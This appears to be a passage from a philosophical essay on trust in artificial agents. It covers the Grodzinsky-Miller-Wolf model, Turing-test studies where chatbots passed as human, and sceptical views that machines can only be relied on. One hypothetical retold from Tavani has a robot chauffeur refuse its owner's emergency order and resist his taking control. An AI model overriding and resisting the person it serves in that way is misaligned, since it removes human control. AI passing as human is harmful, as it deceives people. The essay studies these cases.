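The question mark in H?E-trust has a similar weakness, because it is unclear whether the trustor must be aware of the doubt. If so, the suspicious professor has H?E-trust but the employee, who had no doubt, does not. If the trustor only has to be unable to tell whether the trustee is human or artificial, the employee qualifies, but only an outsider or a later investigator can apply the label. The paper's treatment of the case favours this second reading. Recording both belief and fact would describe the employee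 better, since he believed the trustee was human when it was artificial.

Even that record is correct only if the fakes met the model's definition of an artificial agent. If the fraudsters spoke live behind generated faces, the trustees were people, and the AI was part of the channel. In discussing education, Wolf and colleagues note that a chatbot can be part of the channel, but their code has no letter for this. The employee also needed to know whether the others were the particular colleagues they appeared to be, not only whether they were human, because a skilled human impostor could have deceived him too.

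### Telling humans from machines

Wolf and colleagues added no face-to-face classes with a question mark because they judged that no robot could yet pass for a human in person. In their conclusion, however, they mention evidence of face-to-face encounters in which people did not know, or at least were not sure, that they were dealing with a machine. One source they cite there is the news report of the Zoom call, but that call was electronic by their own definition, so it gives no reason to change the table.

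Their argument for the omission is still incomplete. They say that all agents can categorize each other face to face, but the fact that robots do not fool people shows only that human trustors can do this. A warehouse robot with poor sensors might mistake a humanoid robot for a worker. Adding four classes, for a total of sixteen, would cover such cases.

The authors also cite a theoretical claim that a chatbot can keep up convincing human behaviour for at most fifteen minutes. The claim comes from a preprint of *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who has perfect samples of human behaviour and can use any learning method she likes. Her program only has to choose human-like behaviour somewhat more often than chance. They prove that no method can reliably find such a program in a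 practical amount of time, because the resources required grow astronomically as situations become more complex. From this, they infer that rigorous tests will expose any supposedly human-like AI.

A longer conversation is a more complex situation, so this reasoning is consistent with some time limit. But the proof rules out a method that works for every pattern of behaviour, and human conversation may be one of the easier patterns. Only experiments can show how long a given chatbot remains convincing.

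Jones and Bergen (2026) ran such an experiment for fifteen minutes in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. Each interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided which was the person. Random guessing would favour the AI half the time. Interrogators chose GPT-5 over the real person in 59 percent of games and LLaMa-3.1 in 56 percent. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in only 17 percent, so they were not guessing throughout.

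The result does not strictly refute a limit of "at most" fifteen minutes, because no game lasted longer. But nothing suggests that the systems were close to failing, since interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. In the researchers' earlier five-minute games, longer conversations did help interrogators detect LLaMa-3.1. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, which would give better evidence.

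The systems also had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4.5 won 73 percent of the five-minute games with this persona and 36 percent with only a brief instruction to pass as human. Whoever writes such instructions belongs under D, as one of the people who put the agent to use. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before the fifteen-minute test, so the researchers had to use GPT-5. This is the version problem of 2011, since nobody can now check how GPT-4.5 would have done in the longer games.

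Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, found the opposite with no time limit. Only one participant mistook GPT-4 for the human, and participants needed more than five minutes to decide. More time may have helped them, but GPT-4 is older than GPT-5, so the experiment does not show that unlimited time would let people identify current systems.

Speech was harder to fake than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test in which listeners judged the best system human in 38 percent of English cases, compared with 87 percent for real speakers. In Chinese the figures were 37 and 70 percent. The systems included GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, so a caller's voice may now be a weaker clue to whether the caller is human. In the Chinese cases, listeners also took real people for machines three times out of ten. An honest person can therefore lose trust because of mistaken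 suspicion, as an honest student might lose the professor's.

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones concludes that people who deal with strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. If so, H?E-trust is the normal case for text conversations between strangers. In 2011, Grodzinsky and colleagues considered one response, a common protocol under which everyone treats human and artificial partners alike. People would not have to guess, but machines could no longer use their speed when dealing with each other, and many people would still prefer to know who or what they were talking to.

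## Can machines be trusted, or only relied on?

People may have reasons beyond speed or comfort for wanting to know whether they are talking to a machine. Many philosophers hold that nobody can trust a machine, only rely on it. If they are right, at least half of the model's eight classes describe something other than trust.

### The sceptical argument

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

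1. Trust requires a trustee that has goodwill, can choose whether to honour the trust, or bears responsibility for what it does.
2. Artificial agents have no goodwill, make no such choices and bear no responsibility.
3. People can therefore rely on artificial agents, but cannot trust them.

As Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, the sceptical view is that AI is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. A person with ill will is untrustworthy, but on this view neither word applies to a machine, just as no colour applies to a number.

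Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) directs the argument at a European Commission expert group whose 2019 guidelines called for "trustworthy AI". Ryan tests AI against three accounts of trust. On the rational account, trust is a prediction, based on evidence, that someone will do something. The affective account adds that the trustor expects the trustee to act out of goodwill. On the normative account, the trustor expects the trustee to do what it ought to do, and may blame it if it does not.

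| Component of trust | Rational | Affective | Normative | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the trustee | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Belief in its competence | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Vulnerability to its actions | Required | Required | Required | Yes |
| Possible betrayal | Not required | Required | Required | No |
| Motive of the trustee | Any | Goodwill | Commitment to the trustor | No |

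AI passes only the rational test, and Ryan denies that it is a test of trust. In an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but if it changed, they would be disappointed but not betrayed. This counts as trust on the rational account, so Ryan concludes that the account describes reliance. By the same reasoning, Taddeo's network agents do not trust one another, because they go by past performance.

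The employer example shows that prediction alone is not enough for trust between people, but goodwill may not be the missing element. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, cites the example of a confidence trickster, who relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Ferrario adds that professionals can trust one another for their competence with little regard to feelings or morals. The normative account explains such cases better, because professionals usually have obligations to each other, so the sceptic's strongest argument is the one based on responsibility.

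Ess (2020), in *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies*, emphasises choice instead. Someone who steps onto a ladder relies on it but does not trust it, because whether it holds depends on its design, materials and condition, not on any choice the ladder makes. In Ess's view, more sophisticated machines cannot be trusted either, because they lack *phronesis*, or practical judgment, which includes working out which norms apply to a particular situation. Without it, a machine could neither choose to honour a person's trust nor judge whether that person deserved trust.

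Ryan's argument concerns trustees, so it rules out the four classes with an artificial trustee. Ess's argument also rules out artificial trustors, leaving only HHP-trust and HHE-trust. It depends on the claim that computers cannot fully reproduce practical judgment, which Ess presents as likely but not proven. Better performance by machines would not settle whether they can trust or be trusted, because Ess also links human choice to conscious experience.

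### The ladder and the six principles

Suppose Dana, the car buyer, borrows a ladder to clear a gutter. She delegates something important to it, holding her up, as principle 2 requires. She takes a risk, which is higher if she knows nothing about the ladder's age or condition (principle 3), and she expects to gain a clear gutter (principle 4). Principle 5 does not require the ladder to be aware of her trust. If the ladder holds, she will climb it more readily next time (principle 6).

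That leaves principle 1, which requires each party to be human or artificial. A ladder is artificial in the ordinary sense, so it fails this principle only because Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf mean an artificial *agent*. If delegation also requires an agent, as someone might object, then principle 2 excludes the ladder for the same reason.

The requirement of agency does not exclude every machine that sceptics would exclude. An ordinary ladder does not adapt itself, so it is not an artificial agent. But Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf define adaptation so broadly that an electronic ladder could qualify if it monitored its own wear for months and lowered its load limit accordingly. Dana could then have HAP-trust in it, even though it would have no more goodwill, choice or responsibility than the ordinary ladder.

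The principles can also count reliance between people as trust. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, recalls Baier's example of the people of Königsberg, who supposedly organised part of their day around Immanuel Kant's punctual walks. They depended on Kant for something useful and risked being late, and Kant did not need to know. If this counts as delegation, it is HHP-trust, but Baier meant the example to show reliance without trust. In 2010 Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf complained that writers used "trust" and "reliance" inconsistently, but their own six principles do not separate the two.

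### A broad word by stipulation

Grodzinsky and colleagues can accept this result because they define TRUST more broadly than the traditional idea. They claim only that a program's behaviour would look like trust to an observer, not that the program experiences trust as a person does. They also decline to call artificial agents moral agents. A sceptic could therefore accept the whole model as a classification of delegation under risk, and reserve the word "trust" for some cases with a human trustee.

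Viehoff makes a similar point about the authors' 2020 chapter, *Trust in Artificial Agents* (in *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, edited by Judith Simon, pp. 298–312). Viehoff attributes the label "TRUST*" to the chapter and argues that such labels refer to a separate phenomenon, so using them need not conflict with accounts that limit trust to agents with advanced capacities. Grodzinsky and colleagues describe the chapter as an examination of the philosophy of trust in artificial intelligence, and Wolf and colleagues recommend it as a comprehensive study of trust in artificial agents. Ess refers readers to it for Taddeo's account of trust and for discussion of trust in the people who develop artificial agents.

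Readers can still misunderstand the model, even though the stipulation prevents a contradiction. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf want to help developers build agents "worthy of trust", and they say that people should not trust systems whose decision processes are hidden. Most readers will take "trust" in its ordinary sense there, so the sceptics' question matters to the model's practical advice even if it does not arise under the model's definitions.

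### Machines that might choose

The computer ethicist John Weckert accepts that trust requires choice but, as Ess reports, argues that some machines are, or will become, autonomous enough to choose whether to honour a person's trust. Meeting the model's definition of an artificial agent would not show that a machine can do this. The definition requires only that it run for long stretches without supervision, which a program can do without choosing anything in Weckert's sense.

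The philosopher Herman Tavani defends a more limited kind of trust with a story that Ryan retells. Tavani imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. His wife urgently needs to reach a hospital, so he orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take control. Tavani feels let down, but admits that calling this a betrayal would be unfair, because the robot's programming left it no alternative.

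Ryan takes the admission to show that Tavani's trust was misplaced, since only a full moral agent can betray anyone. Tavani himself concludes that the *level* of trust was unwarranted, so a lower level could have been reasonable. A passenger might reasonably trust Johnny-Bot to keep the car on the road, but not to weigh an emergency against a traffic law. Their central disagreement is about whether a relation that can never involve betrayal should be called trust.

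Tavani and Jeff Buechner also argue that people can trust a whole network of humans and machines. Their example is a passenger who resents an airline for bad service without resenting any particular employee. Ryan replies that this example undermines their argument, because if we can trust an airline without trusting each member of staff, we can also trust eBay as a company while only relying on its algorithms. Both sides accept that a company can be a trustee, but the model's codes have no letter for a company.

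### Trust without goodwill

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen rejects the first premise. In Viehoff's summary, Nguyen holds that we trust something when we rely on it with an "unquestioning attitude", immediately accepting that it will do what we need and tending to brush aside doubts. People can take this attitude toward ropes, phones and even the ground. Dana trusts a ladder if she climbs it without wondering whether it will hold, but merely relies on it if she tests every rung.

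This account explains how much we depend on things we have stopped checking, which the sceptics' account leaves out. It does not imply that such trust is wise. The Prindle Institute's podcast episode *A Different Way of Thinking about Trust with C. Thi Nguyen* raises the concern that unquestioning trust in technology makes life easier but leaves people vulnerable to powerful corporations without their noticing.

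Nguyen's account and the model each count some cases as trust that the other does not. Someone who searches with Google out of habit clearly trusts it on Nguyen's account, but the case fits principle 2 badly if that principle requires a conscious decision. When Dana checks every message her shopping agent sends, she has TRUST in it under principle 2, but does not trust it in Nguyen's sense. Nguyen's account also has awkward results for trust between people. The residents of Königsberg would trust Kant as soon as they stopped checking whether he was on time. Viehoff also cites apparent cases of people who trust someone while still monitoring them.

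Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp base trustworthiness on a machine's function instead. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, explains that they define it as a disposition to meet the obligations that the function creates. A credit-scoring system may need to explain why it refused a mortgage, while a diagnostic system may not need to explain its results if patients could not follow the explanation. Donati objects that this definition is so broad that it covers relations with no moral side. A ladder, for example, also has a function and may be strongly disposed to fulfil it.

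### Which concept serves us best?

Viehoff suggests asking which concept of trust would be most useful, instead of which is correct. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, make sense of how people feel when trust fails, and account for distrust. Viehoff finds that a concept limited to agents and one that includes objects could each meet these requirements, provided everyone used the same one consistently.

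Sceptics use betrayal as a test of trust, and since a phone cannot betray its owner, the test seems to favour the narrower concept. Viehoff points out that betrayal is also too strong a word for many failures between people. A teacher whose student misses an online appointment is annoyed rather than betrayed, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels more than ordinary disappointment. On this view, failures of trust all involve the sudden reversal of an expectation. This weakens the sceptics' test, although it leaves out blame, which the student may deserve but the bow cannot.

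Viehoff also notes that if trust does not apply to machines, neither does distrust, a drawback of the narrow concept that sceptics tend to overlook. On this view, a person who suspects a search engine of favouring certain results could say that it is unreliable, but not that she distrusts it. The six principles do not define distrust either, so the model would need an addition to describe her attitude.

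Zanotti and colleagues keep the word "trust" for AI but distinguish it from trust between people. Both kinds of trust involve reliability, require an ethical element as well, and help people cope with risk. Between people, the ethical element may be goodwill or a moral obligation. For AI, it includes fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

One of their examples is software that detects skin cancer, some of which performs worse on dark skin. Suppose a system is right in 95 percent of cases on light skin and 70 percent on dark skin, and nine tenths of the test cases involve light skin. Its overall score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.925, which would pass Taddeo's threshold of 0.9. Separate scores would reveal the lower accuracy on dark skin, so a sceptic could answer that the system is simply unreliable for those patients. That is a fair answer about accuracy, but patients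 cannot learn from a score who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, or how much a doctor should oversee the system.

Zanotti and colleagues reject a single notion of trust for people and machines because it would have to be so general that it lost what is distinctive about each. They do not direct this objection at the object-oriented model, but its TRUST class is a notion of that kind. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf could reply that a class hierarchy is meant to solve this problem, since subclasses can hold whatever is special to each kind of trust. But their subclasses contain little beyond the three-letter codes, so the objection has some force until someone fills them in.

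Donati places artificial agents between people and inanimate objects. A self-driving car may have to choose whom to endanger in an unavoidable collision, so its failure differs morally from a bookshelf's collapse. High stakes alone cannot explain the difference, because a landmine also kills. Donati considers this objection and replies that an autonomous weapon, unlike a landmine, assesses the situation and makes a decision. The reply therefore depends on whether machines really choose, which is disputed. Donati suggests that trust comes in degrees between objects and people but does not say how to measure them.

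### Reliance first

Ferrario offers a way to measure them by starting from reliance, which everyone agrees is possible with machines. In this account, as in Taddeo's, trust is a property of reliance. It comes in degrees, and people who rely on something always trust it to some extent. We can then ask how much Dana trusts the ladder and whether its condition justifies that much trust.

Ferrario expects good reliance on AI to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated. The example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. His reliance is appropriate if he follows the system when it is right and his own judgment when it is wrong. It is efficient if he does this without wasting time or effort. It is calibrated if he relies on the system because of what it can actually do. Bob makes good decisions, but he studies the system's documentation and keeps asking colleagues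 for second opinions. His colleagues do equally well with fewer checks, so they trust the system more.

This account also fixes a weakness in Taddeo's formula, which measures e-trust only by supervision. If hospital rules force Bob to make certain checks, his attitude can no longer be inferred from them. In Ferrario's account, Bob's level of trust can therefore rise with his confidence in the system, even if he checks it just as much.

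A sceptic will say that Ferrario has only renamed confident, unsupervised reliance. If the women in Potter's example stopped monitoring their employer because the law deters him so well, they would trust him a great deal by Ferrario's measure. Ferrario expects some scholars to keep modelling trust in AI on trust between people, and defends the account as useful for studying how people use AI. For that purpose, the account has an advantage over TRUST because it names quantities that researchers can try to measure.

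### Who answers for the machine?

Ryan's practical worry is that if companies call their AI trustworthy, people may hold the system responsible for its failures and overlook its makers. Some writers argue that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody fully controls it. Ryan replies that companies have a duty to make their products safe, and that it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash because the car's software made the decision.

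Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf agree about the developers' responsibility. Grodzinsky and colleagues put developers at the centre of the discussion in 2011. Wolf and colleagues later drew them, labelled D, behind every trusted artificial agent, even where the developers "would rather not be involved", which makes them hard to overlook when using the full diagram.

But the code leaves out D, so a company could truthfully report that customers have HAE-trust in its shopping agent without mentioning itself. D also combines the company, its programmers and the people who label its data, without showing which of them must answer for a particular failure. The philosopher Philip Nickel's account, which Viehoff describes, would help here. On his account, a doctor who gives a diagnostic system some discretion expects the system to do its job but directs any blame at its designer. The model could include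 this rule and keep its broad use of "trust".

Ryan proposes the term "reliable AI" instead. That would avoid any suggestion of goodwill, but like "trustworthy AI", it doesn't determine who must pay for damage, and a company can also call its product reliable and then dismiss a failure as a freak event.

Whether talk of trust shifts blame depends on how people react. Viehoff sees a danger when people apply "trust" to machines but keep expectations that suit only people. Viehoff also cites experiments in which young adults attributed more agency and responsibility to autonomous technology than older people did. These results suggest that some people hold machines responsible, but not that the word "trust" causes them to. The website owners who shamed the people behind disobedient bots offer slight evidence that trust doesn't shift blame, since they seem to have expected the bots to behave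 well and still blamed the humans.

### Reception and rivals

Wolf and colleagues counted 70 citations of the 2011 article on Google Scholar in 2024 and discuss three of the citing works. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention the model in a review of the ethics of algorithms, and treat trust in artificial agents as part of a larger set of questions about trusting algorithms. Hou and Jansen, who reviewed research on trust among software producers and users, stress shared information and risk. Wolf and colleagues connect this emphasis with their uncategorized agent, since someone who doesn't know what the other party is lacks a crucial piece of information.

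The third work, by Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, presents a rival model that builds trust in layers. It begins with the simple trust that a small child can have. If the trustor also believes that this trust is justified, it becomes reflective trust. The layers classify trust by the trustor's attitude, while the three-letter codes classify it by the parties and the channel. An analyst could use both and record that Dana has reflective HAE-trust in her shopping agent. The codes alone would not show whether she thinks her trust is justified.

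Ferrario has since criticised the 2011 account for consisting only of high-level principles on topics such as delegation and risk. Ferrario overlooks the eight classes and the two-stage analysis, but the criticism is fair about measurement, because the model provides no way to measure how much TRUST a person has in a machine.

The 2024 revision contains no new data, and Wolf and colleagues mention no software built with the model. They say only that including a model of trust in the development process "might" lead developers to consider their products' effects on society. As a simple test, researchers could ask several analysts to apply the model to the same cases, such as the $25 million call, and compare their answers. The analysts would probably agree more often on the codes than on the socio-technical context. A harder test would be to compare products from teams that used the model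 with products from teams that did not.

Ferrario proposes an experiment for the reliance-based account, in which doctors like Bob would use either a standard AI system or one that also explains its results. Researchers would track how often the doctors relied on it appropriately and how much they trusted it over time. Ferrario acknowledges that no one has yet systematically validated the account's measure of trust.
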